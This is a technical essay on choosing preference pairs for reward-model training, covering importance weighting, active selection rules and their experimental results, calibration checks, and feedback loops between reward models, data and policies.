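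Byrd and Lipton also found that removing examples of one class did shift the network's predictions, and that weights did not undo the shift. Penalising large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, but how much depended on the strength of the penalty. Wang (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributes the weights' weak effect to the log loss, which falls off exponentially as predictions become more confident. A loss that declines more slowly restored the effect and improved test accuracy by as much as 9% over weighted log loss. With such a loss, the gaps between a reward model's scores would generally no longer equal the log-odds of a preference, so the developer would have to recalibrate the scores.

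### Training for about one pass

These results are less worrying for most reward models, which train for only about one pass over the data. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the weights became irrelevant only after long training. BERT, a language model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four passes, took over 100 passes to settle when the weights were extreme.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network separated the common digits from each other by step 40, but the rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their theory, training reaches the same final solution either way, so the weights affect only how fast the network learns, and therefore what it has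 learned if training stops early.

A single pass also makes a fixed dataset resemble a stream, because each pair is new when it arrives. The network cannot have memorised the pair's label, and the weighted step follows the gradient of the intended objective on average. Driss and colleagues confirmed that weights can influence a large reward model in one pass. They learned the weights on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and applied them unchanged to models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The weighted models had a lower loss on science and coding preferences at every size.

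However, Driss and colleagues chose their weights to lower the loss on a target set, not to undo a known selection rule. Their result shows that weights can work in this setting, but they didn't test inverse probabilities. Very large inverse weights could be harder to use in a single pass, because each pair gets only one update. Many training programs limit the size of an update, which would cancel part of the correction. Capping the weights would also weaken it. With a cap of 20, the confidently wrong pair with a weight of 150 would have only 13% of its proper influence. Raising β towards 1 in the final stage, as prioritised replay does, would correct only the pairs that come late in the pass.

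Weighting therefore helps most when the reward model is misspecified, there are many labels, the weights are moderate and the training run is short. If the model can already fit every kind of pair, weighting helps little unless selection depended on the labels.

### Declaring a target

Importance weights convert one distribution into another, and someone has to choose the target distribution. LURE uses the pool as the target, so reweighting restores the pool's distribution, including the effects of any old policy that generated its answers or any filter that removed some of them beforehand. No formula can determine whether a rare medical question should count as much as a common recipe request, or whether the comparisons should match the starting model's answers or the current policy's.

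Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that scores language models from users' votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a sampling rule that favours the pairs of models for which one more vote would narrow the confidence interval most. They then weight each vote by one over the probability of choosing that pair. With these weights, the fitted scores reflect the stated target, a uniform distribution over pairs of models, whichever pairs the rule favoured. The method requires every pair to have a nonzero probability of being chosen. Its confidence intervals remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.

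According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however often the platform shows each model. But they are unbiased only relative to the declared target. In the three-way cycle from the previous section, adding a paraphrase of B was enough to break the tie. If a developer entered a near-copy of a model already on the leaderboard, weighting the new set of pairs equally could change the ranking in the same way, because the target would change even though the scores remained unbiased.

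Reweighting model pairs also does not change the mix of prompts or voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the platform, notes that the Bradley-Terry model assumes unbiased sampling, and weighting model pairs satisfies only part of that assumption. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) defines the target more completely as the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores under a fixed distribution of prompts and equal weight for every pair of models. A reward-model team could write a similar definition that also specifies which language models generate the answers and who judges them.

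### Sampling for the policy's benefit

Sometimes uneven sampling is the right choice and correcting it would be a mistake. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) start from the intended objective of policy training, the true reward minus β times the KL divergence. They ask which pairs of answers annotators should compare so that fitting the labels also improves this objective.

Suppose the model predicts a gap d for a pair and the true gap is d*. The log loss pushes the gap with strength σ(d*) − σ(d), which for small errors is about q(1 − q)(d* − d), where q = σ(d). The policy objective requires a push proportional to d* − d, without the factor q(1 − q). That factor is 0.25 for a predicted tie and 0.105 for a predicted gap of 2, so under the log loss an error at a predicted gap of 2 has 42% as much influence as the same error at a predicted tie.

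Showing annotators the second kind of pair more often corrects this. The theoretical version of PILAF samples pairs in proportion to how often the policy would produce them, multiplied by 1/(q(1 − q)), which cancels the unwanted factor. Uncertainty sampling in proportion to q(1 − q) would instead show the second kind of pair less often, reducing its influence from 42% to about 18%.

PILAF produces these pairs by drawing both answers from the current policy half the time. Otherwise it draws one answer from a version of the policy pushed further from the starting model and the other from a version pulled back towards it. This takes about 1.5 times as much computation per pair as ordinary sampling but the same number of labels. The half-and-half split only approximates the theory, and the approximation works best when β is small.

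Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on an 8-billion-parameter language model with direct preference optimization, so the policy served as its own reward model. A separate reward model replaced the human annotators and also measured the final reward. The first three columns show results from training on a large batch of new pairs, and the last shows results from training with new pairs at every step. Higher values are better except for KL divergence.

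| How the two answers are drawn | Reward | KL divergence | Objective | Objective, new pairs at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8, by the policy's own estimate | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| One from the policy, one from the starting model | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 | −6.42 |

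In the batch setting, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. But the simulated annotator followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the experiment does not show how PILAF behaves when preferences are inconsistent. With real annotators, changing the mix of pairs could also change which compromise between conflicting preferences the model learns.

### Checks a team can run

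To compute weights correctly, a team should record each pair's selection probability when the pair is considered, along with the draw number and pool size, because the model that produced the probability will soon change. If several selection rules apply in turn, the weight should use the product of their probabilities. LURE weights have an expected average of 1, so an average far below 1 suggests either that the records contain an error or that the rare pairs with large weights have not yet been drawn.

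Those records also make it possible to train one reward model with the weights and one without. If selection ignored the labels and the model can fit every kind of pair, the two should differ only by noise. A clear difference on some kind of question indicates that the model is misspecified there or that selection depended on the labels.

To find out which of the two models is better, the team needs a test set drawn at random from the target distribution before selection begins, with every pair labelled. Test pairs chosen by the same rule as the training pairs would over-represent the questions that the rule favours and could hide errors on the rest. If labelling random pairs is too expensive, a team can select test pairs actively and apply LURE to the result. Farquhar and colleagues recommend this use even for neural networks, since the test pairs are not used in training.

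A few heavily weighted labels may determine which answers rank highest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) presents a method for checking whether removing a small fraction of votes would change a leaderboard, and for identifying the votes responsible. A simpler check for reward models is to leave out the pairs with the largest weights, retrain, and compare the scores.

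Average accuracy can miss a shrunken gap, so the team should also check calibration, meaning whether answers given an 80% chance of winning by the model win about 80% of the time. It should check this separately for each topic, for short and long answers, and for pairs that the rule was likely or unlikely to select. The check by length matters because Driss and colleagues found that several automatic selection methods favoured longer answers when they kept only a small share of the data. With 400 random test pairs in a group, the standard error on an 80% preference is 2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the earlier shrinkage from 80% to 68% under loss-based sampling.

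Very strong preferences are harder to check. Telling a 99% preference from a 99.75% one takes about 700 labels in that group alone. The corresponding reward gaps are 4.6 and 6.0, and in policy training with β = 0.1, the difference between them changes the odds between the two answers by a factor of about a million.

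## What selection has done in reward-model experiments

Researchers mostly test selection rules to find ways to save labels. They give several rules the same label budget and compare the resulting models, but rarely check whether the rules changed the size of the reward gaps.

### Trials on human labels

Choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement goes back at least to Christiano and colleagues in 2017. *RewardUQ* lists their work under both ensembles of reward models and uncertainty-based selection. Gleave and Irving later applied BALD, the information-gain score, to preferences between language-model answers and found no benefit over random selection.

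Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, attribute this partly to choosing pairs in batches. BALD scores each pair as if the model will be retrained before the next choice. But annotation projects collect many labels at a time, and the highest-scoring pairs in a batch are often near-copies of one another, so most of them add little. Their rule, BAL-PM, also favors prompts whose language-model embeddings are far from those of prompts already chosen.

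BAL-PM selected from a pool of about 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, with another 51,000 held out for testing. The reward model was an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. BAL-PM reached the same held-out log-likelihood as random selection with about 33% fewer labels. On comparisons of news summaries, which the model never trained on, it needed about 68% fewer.

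The log-likelihood is the negative log loss, so it depends on the size of the predicted gaps as well as their order. The rule did not choose the test comparisons, so the score also includes any harm that the changed mix did to common prompts. That makes it the most relevant measurement in any of these trials, although a single average can't show which gaps changed. There was also little room for improvement, because the log loss on the Reddit data was around 0.62, and even a perfect model has a loss of 0.61 on pairs that split annotators 70 to 30. Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between labellers at 60% to 75%.

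Zhao and Jun also used human labels from the HH-RLHF dataset to test their greedy rule, which favours pairs whose order is still in doubt. They trained a linear scoring function on frozen embeddings from a 2-billion-parameter model, added labels in batches of 50, and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. The greedy rule ordered held-out pairs more accurately than random selection and four other rules. Plain uncertainty sampling started slowly but eventually came close to the greedy rule's accuracy. D-optimal design, which selects pairs to cover many directions in feature space, started well and then improved little.

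The next test used the trained scores to pick the best of 8 answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two public reward models judged the picks. The greedy rule did better than all five alternatives at three label budgets, but its lead over D-optimal design was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero. Both tests depend only on the order of the scores.

### How much a comparison reveals

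The D-optimal rule did better in a larger comparison by Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*. It relies on Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a set of labels determines the fitted parameters. For a score that is a weighted sum of features, each comparison contributes

(difference in features) × (difference in features)ᵀ × p(1 − p),

where p is the predicted preference. The contributions add up to a matrix, and the rule looks for the batch that gives this matrix the largest determinant. Repeating similar comparisons increases the determinant much less than covering new directions does.

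With a single feature x of weight 1, the gap equals the difference in x, and the contribution is x²p(1 − p).

| Gap | Preference | p(1 − p) | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 6.0 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.09 |

The information peaks at a reward gap of 2.4, because at smaller gaps the answers hardly differ and at larger gaps the outcome is nearly certain. This fits the advice in the published version, *Active Reward Modeling*, to compare answers with moderate reward differences.

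When the model has more features, a near-tie can be more informative than any of these pairs. Suppose two answers differ by 2.4 in a feature that the model currently gives no weight, and are otherwise alike. The predicted gap is zero, but the comparison contributes 2.4² × 0.25 = 1.44 to the information about that feature's weight. Uncertainty sampling gives the same priority to a comparison of two paraphrases, which also has a predicted gap of zero but contributes almost no information.

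Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods on the helpful and harmless parts of the Anthropic data, with answers from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. A public reward model replaced the annotators. In each round they drew 500 prompts, formed up to 20,000 candidate pairs, and used each method to choose between 125 and 1,000 of those pairs. The reward model they trained was a small network on fixed embeddings, and they applied the D-optimal rule to the features in its last layer.

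Two versions of the D-optimal rule gave the highest rank correlation between predicted and true scores across 500 answers per prompt, and the highest true score for the answer ranked first. Their results also varied less over five repetitions than those of the other methods, which included entropy, BatchBALD and choosing the largest predicted gap. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining helped the D-optimal versions but had no clear effect on the other methods.

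Comparing answers to different prompts usually improved efficiency, most of all for the entropy rule. The entropy rule probably gained most because answers to different prompts have more varied features, so two answers with nearly equal scores are seldom nearly identical. But these comparisons also change the target distribution. The model learns how good an answer to one prompt is relative to an answer to another, which has no effect on the best policy for either prompt.

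Near-ties are clearly the best pairs to choose when items share no features. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items, each with its own hidden value. One item gives no information about another except through comparisons, so every pair has the same difference in features and only p(1 − p) varies. Their best method pairs items to maximise p(1 − p), much as a Swiss chess tournament pairs players with similar records.

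In the simulation, the method that selected its pairs used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley-Terry fit to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it, although there are only 4,950 different pairs. The two methods also calculate scores differently, so the choice of pairs may not explain the whole difference. The measure of accuracy was the correlation between estimated and true values, which stays the same if every gap between the estimates shrinks by half. A reward model for language has to generalise to answers that nobody has compared, so the simulation is more relevant to leaderboards than to reward models.

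Zhao and Jun built a simulation in which near-ties are a poor use of labels. Of its 100 pairs, described by 15 features, 60 have large gaps and differ in many directions. The other 40 have very small gaps and, apart from the direction that determines preferences, all differ along the same one. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on these 40 pairs and learned little about the other directions. After 20,000 labels, it had established the order of far fewer pairs than any other method. Zhao and Jun's own method did best, but the test counted pairs whose order was statistically clear, which is what their method is designed to maximise.

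The method in this simulation is a practical version of a more elaborate algorithm that has a guarantee on the number of labels. That algorithm allocates labels to reduce the largest ratio of uncertainty to gap size, and it sets a pair aside once the estimated gap is clearly larger than the uncertainty. The smallest achievable ratio largely determines how many labels the algorithm needs. Zhao and Jun prove that the square of this smallest ratio is at most about 1.2 times a theoretical lower bound if no true gap is larger than 2, and at most about 19 times if gaps reach 5. The full guarantee also contains other constants and logarithms.

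The guarantee also requires the algorithm to label all the selected pairs a second time and fit the final model only to the new labels. The first labels influenced which pairs were selected next, and the confidence bound in the proof does not account for this influence. The practical version fits all its labels together, so it loses this part of the guarantee.

### Large predicted gaps

The opposite rule did best in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families wrote an answer, and each rule picked two of the answers. A large language model then rated both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average counted as the preferred one.

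The study proposes two rules for choosing pairs of answers. DRTS draws two plausible reward functions from the model's uncertainty and takes the best answer under one and the worst under the other. DeltaUCB takes the pair with the largest plausible reward gap, given the model's uncertainty. The table shows gains over the starting model, an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 0.506 on average over four benchmarks and 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The study treats differences of at least 0.008 in the four-benchmark average and 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as significant.

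| Rule | Policy trained with DPO, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be best (double Thompson sampling) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Best and worst of all 30, as rated by the judge | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Always a 32-billion-parameter model over a 0.6-billion one | +0.137 | +0.100 |
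| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair did not significantly improve the reward model over random selection, and it produced a worse policy. Trying to select two excellent answers made both the reward model and the policy worse. The two rules that seek a large gap in quality between the answers improved both, and their policies trained on only 5,000 to 10,000 labels beat those trained on 60,000 random pairs. More than half of DRTS's lead over random selection on the four benchmarks came from AlpacaEval 2, but it also led on the other three.

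The rule that always prefers the larger model gave the best policy and the worst reward model, so a good policy result is weak evidence of a good reward model. No judge looks at these pairs, and a reward model can fit the labels by learning to recognise the larger model's style. *ActiveUltraFeedback* gives a related explanation, attributing the reward model's poor result to a lack of diversity.

The advantage of large gaps also depended on the training algorithm. Random pairs did much better with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, than with DPO, but only when the dataset was large. For prompts from the Skywork collection, which its developers curated for reward modelling, the original pairs gave a better reward model than pairs chosen by either new rule. Selection reduces the number of labels needed, but it still requires generating 30 answers to every prompt. The study measured benchmark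 scores and did not compare the learned gaps with true ones.

### Random selection as a strong baseline

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested selection in online DPO, where the current policy generates several answers to each prompt, a judge labels some pairs of these answers, and the policy trains on the labels before generating more. DPO has no separate reward model, so the log ratio between the policy and its starting model serves as an implicit reward.

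The active rule first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those for which the policy assigns low probability to its own answers. From these, it selects the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The rule therefore favours uncertain prompts but confident predictions within each prompt, so it doesn't test the effect of selecting near-ties. The baseline used the same number of labels on randomly chosen pairs.

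The experiments used four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained on 10,000 examples each from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF and from UltraFeedback. The judges included a small, weak reward model (DeBERTa), Skywork-Reward-V2, a safety model called Beaver, and three versions of GPT-5. Each combination was run with three random seeds. The outcome measures were the win rate against the starting model and the change in average accuracy on seven general benchmarks.

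Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 reported combinations, and the active rule did in the other 10. Random selection had the higher rate in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge. The table shows seven of the 27, including the most extreme.

| Data, judge and model | Win rate, random → active | Change in benchmark accuracy, random → active |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% → 66.4% | +0.48 → +0.71 |
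| Harmlessness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% → 61.5% | +1.18 → +0.29 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% → 75.9% | −9.55 → +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9% → 97.4% | −12.35 → −0.39 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork, Gemma-2B | 53.0% → 56.0% | −9.63 → −9.40 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% → 43.9% | +1.11 → −9.42 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% → 49.0% | +0.09 → +0.05 |

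The large drops in accuracy come from runs in which the policy collapsed. Llama-3.2-3B trained with DeBERTa gave fluent replies that had nothing to do with the question. Gemma-2B trained with the Beaver judge wrote shorter and shorter answers until, by step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet its win rate under the same judge was above 70%. A win rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a selection rule has helped.

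Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may prevent collapses in fragile models, because Gemma-2B kept its accuracy on the harmlessness data when trained with it. The evidence is thin, because the difference may come from a single run. Without active selection, the mean change over three runs was −9.55 points with a standard deviation of 15.90, which is about what one run that lost 28 points and two unaffected runs would give. On UltraFeedback with the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost about as much accuracy with active selection as without it, and with the DeBERTa judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost more with active selection.

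The active rule took 181 seconds per cycle of querying and updating, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. The extra time is hard to justify when an automatic judge supplies the labels. It would matter much less if people supplied them, so the case against active selection in human annotation depends on the win rates rather than the computing time.

Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule and no model above 7 billion parameters. They think random pairs do well because the policy's own answers are already informative and the pretrained model needs little steering. The rule may also be part of the reason. The policy starts out identical to its reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the first choice of pairs is arbitrary. Later, the rule favors pairs that the policy already separates. At an implicit reward gap of 3, a label that agrees with the policy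 has a weight of only 0.05 in the update, while one that disagrees has a weight of 0.95. Most labels on the selected pairs therefore change the policy very little, while the rest, including any mistaken ones, have a large effect.

Random selection was also hard to beat in some simulations by Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*. They study how to send each prompt to the language model that will answer it best, so they score models rather than individual answers. Each simulation compared three or five models using 1,000 comparisons, the first 100 or so chosen uniformly at random, and was repeated 100 times. With a joint Bradley-Terry fit and a small set of contexts, three existing selection rules (maximum entropy, maximum information and double Thompson sampling) performed poorly and sometimes did worse than uniform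 sampling.

Their own rule usually beat uniform sampling. It also favors uncertain pairs, but it draws them at random with probability proportional to p(1 − p), so every pair keeps some chance of selection. On 100 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of questions answered by six language models, it predicted nearly 80% of preferences, while uniform sampling did little better than guessing. The gap is surprisingly wide, because the six models included GPT-4 and much weaker ones, which even a modest random sample should separate. On recent votes for five leading models, the two methods did equally badly after 300 comparisons. When every preference is close to even, p(1 − p) is nearly the same for every pair, so the rule samples almost uniformly.

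The simulations measured regret, the difference in true score between the best available model and the one the method recommends. Like accuracy, regret depends on which candidate scores highest, not on the size of the estimated gaps between candidates.

### Near-ties or large gaps

These results look contradictory, but the studies make different assumptions about the goal, the labels and the answers available.

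Zhao and Jun aim to order every pair correctly. Pairs with a large gap need few labels, so most of the labels go to close pairs. Shen and colleagues aim to estimate the weights precisely, so they need pairs whose answers differ in many ways and where the preferred answer is still uncertain. *ActiveUltraFeedback* evaluates a selection rule by the benchmark scores of the trained models. Those scores improve much more when a model learns to avoid bad answers than when it learns to order two nearly equal ones.

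Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels on near-ties carry the most information about the size of the reward gap, even though the usual objection to them is that they are noisy. A label's information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one answer is preferred, so it is highest when the label is hardest to predict. Random mistakes strengthen the case for near-ties. If a tenth of all labels flip, a label on an evenly split pair loses 36% of its information about the gap, while a label on a pair with a 92% preference loses 65%, because real votes for the weaker answer are rare and the flipped labels outnumber them.

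The objection does hold for a judge that is consistent but slightly biased. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, an answer rated 4.25 beats one rated 4.00, just as an answer rated 4.75 beats one rated 1.50. If the judge gives the same ratings every time, the labels never vary, and the log loss treats both preferences as unanimous. Training on near-ties then teaches the model to separate good answers by the judge's small biases, such as a bias toward bullet points. Human annotators would disagree about many of these pairs, which would keep the learned reward gaps small. Selecting pairs with large rating gaps is therefore safer with a single AI judge than with a varied group of people.

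The result also depends on which model predicts the gap. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses a separate reward model to find pairs with a large predicted gap, then trains a policy that has not learned to separate them, so each label starts with a push of 0.5. Oh and colleagues use the policy's own implicit reward, which selects pairs the policy has already learned to separate. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also draws its answers from thirty models of very different sizes, which produce many pairs with a real difference in quality, while Oh and colleagues sample a single policy several times on the same prompt, which produces few.

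The best selection rule may change as labels accumulate. In Zhao and Jun's test on human labels, the D-optimal rule did well early and uncertainty sampling caught up later. A model trained on few labels can't identify the true near-ties, and it learns more from broad comparisons. Once it has learned the main features, the close pairs are left to learn. Mussmann and Liang's experiments likewise support starting uncertainty sampling with a large random sample.

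### Whether the learned reward changed

Most of these measurements would not detect the distortions that the theory predicts. The last column of the table shows whether each result would change if a selection rule kept the answers in the right order but halved all the gaps between their scores.

| Trial | Main measurements | Would halved gaps show? |
|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | Log-likelihood on held-out human labels | Yes, as part of an average |
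| Shen and colleagues | Rank correlation, best of 500 answers | No |
| Zhao and Jun, human labels | Accuracy, best of 8 answers | No |
| Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos | Correlation with true values | No |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | RewardBench 2, benchmarks after DPO | Not in the reward model, only indirectly in the policy |
| Oh and colleagues | Win rate, benchmark accuracy | Only indirectly, through the policy |
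| Roy and colleagues | Regret, accuracy | No |

In the earlier example with two kinds of pair and one parameter, querying only the pairs with large gaps would raise the parameter from 0.58 to 0.67. The model would then predict a gap of 0.67 for the close pairs, whose true gap is 0.2. In policy training with β = 0.1, this would make the odds of the better answer over the other in those pairs about 100 times too high. The effect of selection would be hard to detect, because accuracy, rank correlation and best-of-N selection would not change, and the average log loss would rise by only about 0.003 compared with uniform sampling.

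*RewardUQ* describes a more direct measure, the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins, compares the average predicted preference in each bin with the share of labels that agree, and averages the differences. It counts each pair twice, once in each order, so that which answer is listed first has no effect. If a selection rule shrank every 80% preference to 68%, the measure would show an error of 12 percentage points. But errors on different kinds of question can cancel within a bin. If the model predicts 70% for two equally common kinds, and the true shares are 80% and 60%, the bin looks perfectly calibrated. The main results of these trials do not include separate calibration figures for each kind of question.

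*RewardUQ*'s main finding is that the size of the model and the model it started from affected performance more than the other design choices did. The paper does not test selection rules, but its finding implies that a trial starting from a generic language model may overstate or understate the effect of selection for a team that starts from an existing reward model.

None of these trials compares reward models trained on the same selected pairs with and without importance weights. Roy and colleagues come closest. They estimate the preference between each pair of models, then correct the resulting scores with the observed errors, each divided by the probability of having selected that pair. They compare this estimator with a joint Bradley-Terry fit, but the correction isn't the only difference between the two. When they simulated preferences that no Bradley-Terry model can reproduce, where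 a correction should matter most, the gap between the estimators largely disappeared.

Most of the other selection rules don't allow the comparison. BAL-PM, the greedy rule and the rule that Oh and colleagues test always take the highest-scoring candidates, so the pairs they pass over have no chance of selection and LURE can't correct for them. Shen and colleagues mention a variant that draws pairs at random, with probability proportional to each pair's estimated contribution to the information. With that variant, their set-up would allow a direct test without extra labelling, because the reward model that stands in for the annotators also gives the true gap for every pair.

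## Feedback loops between the reward model, its data and the policy

All these trials evaluate a selection rule by the model it produces. In practice, that model often helps produce the training data for its successor, so an error in one round can change the data used in the next.

### One error in three loops

Suppose a reward model scores confident-sounding answers 2 points above hedged ones, although annotators are evenly split between them, so the correct gap is 0. Whether this error grows or shrinks depends on what the scores influence.

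A reward model's scores can also affect which labeled pairs it trains on next. A sampling rule picks each batch based on the model's current loss on each pair, and training on that batch changes the losses. Here a label for the hedged answer has a loss of 2.13 and a label for the confident one 0.13. A rule that samples in proportion to the loss draws labels for the hedged answer about 17 times as often, so the error shrinks quickly. A rule that drops losses above 2, like the capped losses described earlier, removes every label for the hedged answer. The gap between the two scores then grows, and in the next round those labels look even more like mistakes.

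The scores may instead determine which pairs people label. The model scores a pool of unlabelled pairs, the rule selects some for annotators to label, and the model retrains on the results. Querying in proportion to q(1 − q) selects a pair with a predicted gap of 2 about 42% as often as a predicted tie. If the predicted gap is too large, the new labels pull it towards 0 on average. The prediction becomes less certain, so the rule selects such pairs more often and the correction speeds up. A threshold rule that queries only pairs with predicted gaps below 1.5 never selects these pairs, so the error can persist.

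The longest loop runs through the policy. The policy trains on the reward model's scores, annotators compare its answers, and the developer fits a new reward model to those comparisons, which then trains the next policy. If the starting model writes confident and hedged answers equally often, policy training with β = 1 raises the confident share to 88%. About 21% of the pairs drawn from this policy still compare a confident answer with a hedged one, down from 50%. Annotators choose each kind equally often in those pairs, so fitting the new reward model to them brings the reward gap between the two kinds back to 0. With β = 0.1, the odds of a confident answer become about 485 million to 1. Annotators then never see a hedged answer, so the new labels can't correct the error.

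### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, work out the general mathematics of a model that changes its own data. They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, for example, which makes default more likely. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. Each round of retraining then sets

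θ(next) = the parameters that minimise the average loss on data from D(θ(current)).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model.

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit. The strong convexity γ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss, and the smoothness M limits how fast the gradient changes with the parameters or the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εM/γ. **If ε is below γ/M, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.**

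If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one example, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. With retraining, the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable prediction exists.

Reward models do not meet the theorem's conditions. The curvature of the log loss with respect to the gap is q(1 − q), which falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to 0.018 at a gap of 4. A neural network's loss is also not convex in its parameters. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), a stable model may not exist in such cases, or may be too hard to compute. The theorem is still useful for identifying two causes of instability in a loop, data that respond strongly to the model and a loss that is nearly flat.

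A stable model is also not necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on a feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and on the model's own prediction. The model predicts that the chance of heads is 0.5 + θX. With both influences set to 0.2, the true chance is 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2θX. Retraining repeatedly from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25, where the predicted and true chances of heads are both 75% when X is +1. But θ = 1/3 has a lower average squared error on the data it produces, 0.183 against 0.188. It predicts 83% when X is +1 and the true chance is 77%, but it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

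A developer would not want a reward model to lower its loss by leading the policy towards answers that are easy to compare. Repeated retraining doesn't optimise for this, because each round treats the current data as fixed. The stop-gradient in prioritised replay has the same effect. Even so, neither the stable model nor the one with the lowest loss on its own data is necessarily the most accurate on the developer's target distribution.

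### Feedback through the inputs and through the labels

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that the effect of feedback depends on which part of the data responds to the model. If the model changes only how often each input appears, and never removes one, a model that can express any function fits the same one every round. Errors can build up when the model changes the labels, as might happen if annotators see its score before they judge or users grow used to the style it favours.

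Let s be the log-odds that annotators would give without this influence, and suppose the model shifts them by b times its current gap. Hardt proves that retraining with the log loss then follows

new gap = s + b × old gap,

which settles at s/(1 − b) if b lies between −1 and 1. For an 80% preference with b = 0.3, a model that starts at 0 learns gaps of 1.39, 1.80 and 1.93, and settles at 1.98, which corresponds to a preference of 88%. If b is 1 or more, the gap grows without limit.

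This feedback can be measured from successive rounds. The gap rose by 0.42 and then by 0.12, and the ratio of the second change to the first, before rounding, is b = 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 × 1.39 from 1.80 recovers the uninfluenced gap of 1.39. The calculation works only if b is constant and there are enough labels to keep sampling noise well below the changes.

Hardt also proves that, for squared loss, a large enough penalty on the size of the predictions makes retraining converge even when the positive feedback is strong. If b is the same for all inputs, the resulting predictions have the right ranking but the wrong scale. If b varies between kinds of input, the predictions for each kind are scaled by a different factor.

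The feedback is strongest when an earlier model supplies the labels. Hardt analyses language models retrained on a mixture of real text and their own output, and the same algebra applies to preference labels. Suppose people prefer A 80% of the time, the first reward model predicts 50%, and each new training set takes 90% of its labels from the previous model and 10% from people. The error shrinks by a tenth each round, from 30 percentage points to about 3 after 22 rounds. If the developer keeps every earlier label and adds new ones in the same proportions, the error falls only as the number of rounds to the power −0.1, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

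### Sampling from the current policy

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies the loop through the policy most directly. It analyses policies trained on preferences without a separate reward model. The setting has one prompt, a fixed list of possible answers, and a table giving the probability that people prefer each answer to each of the others. The developer draws both answers in a pair independently from a sampling distribution μ, and a KL penalty keeps the new policy close to a reference policy.

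Most of their results concern Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which rewards an answer for its average win rate instead of a Bradley-Terry score. With β as the strength of the KL penalty (Chen and colleagues use the symbol for its inverse), the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the reference) × e^(average win rate against μ / β).

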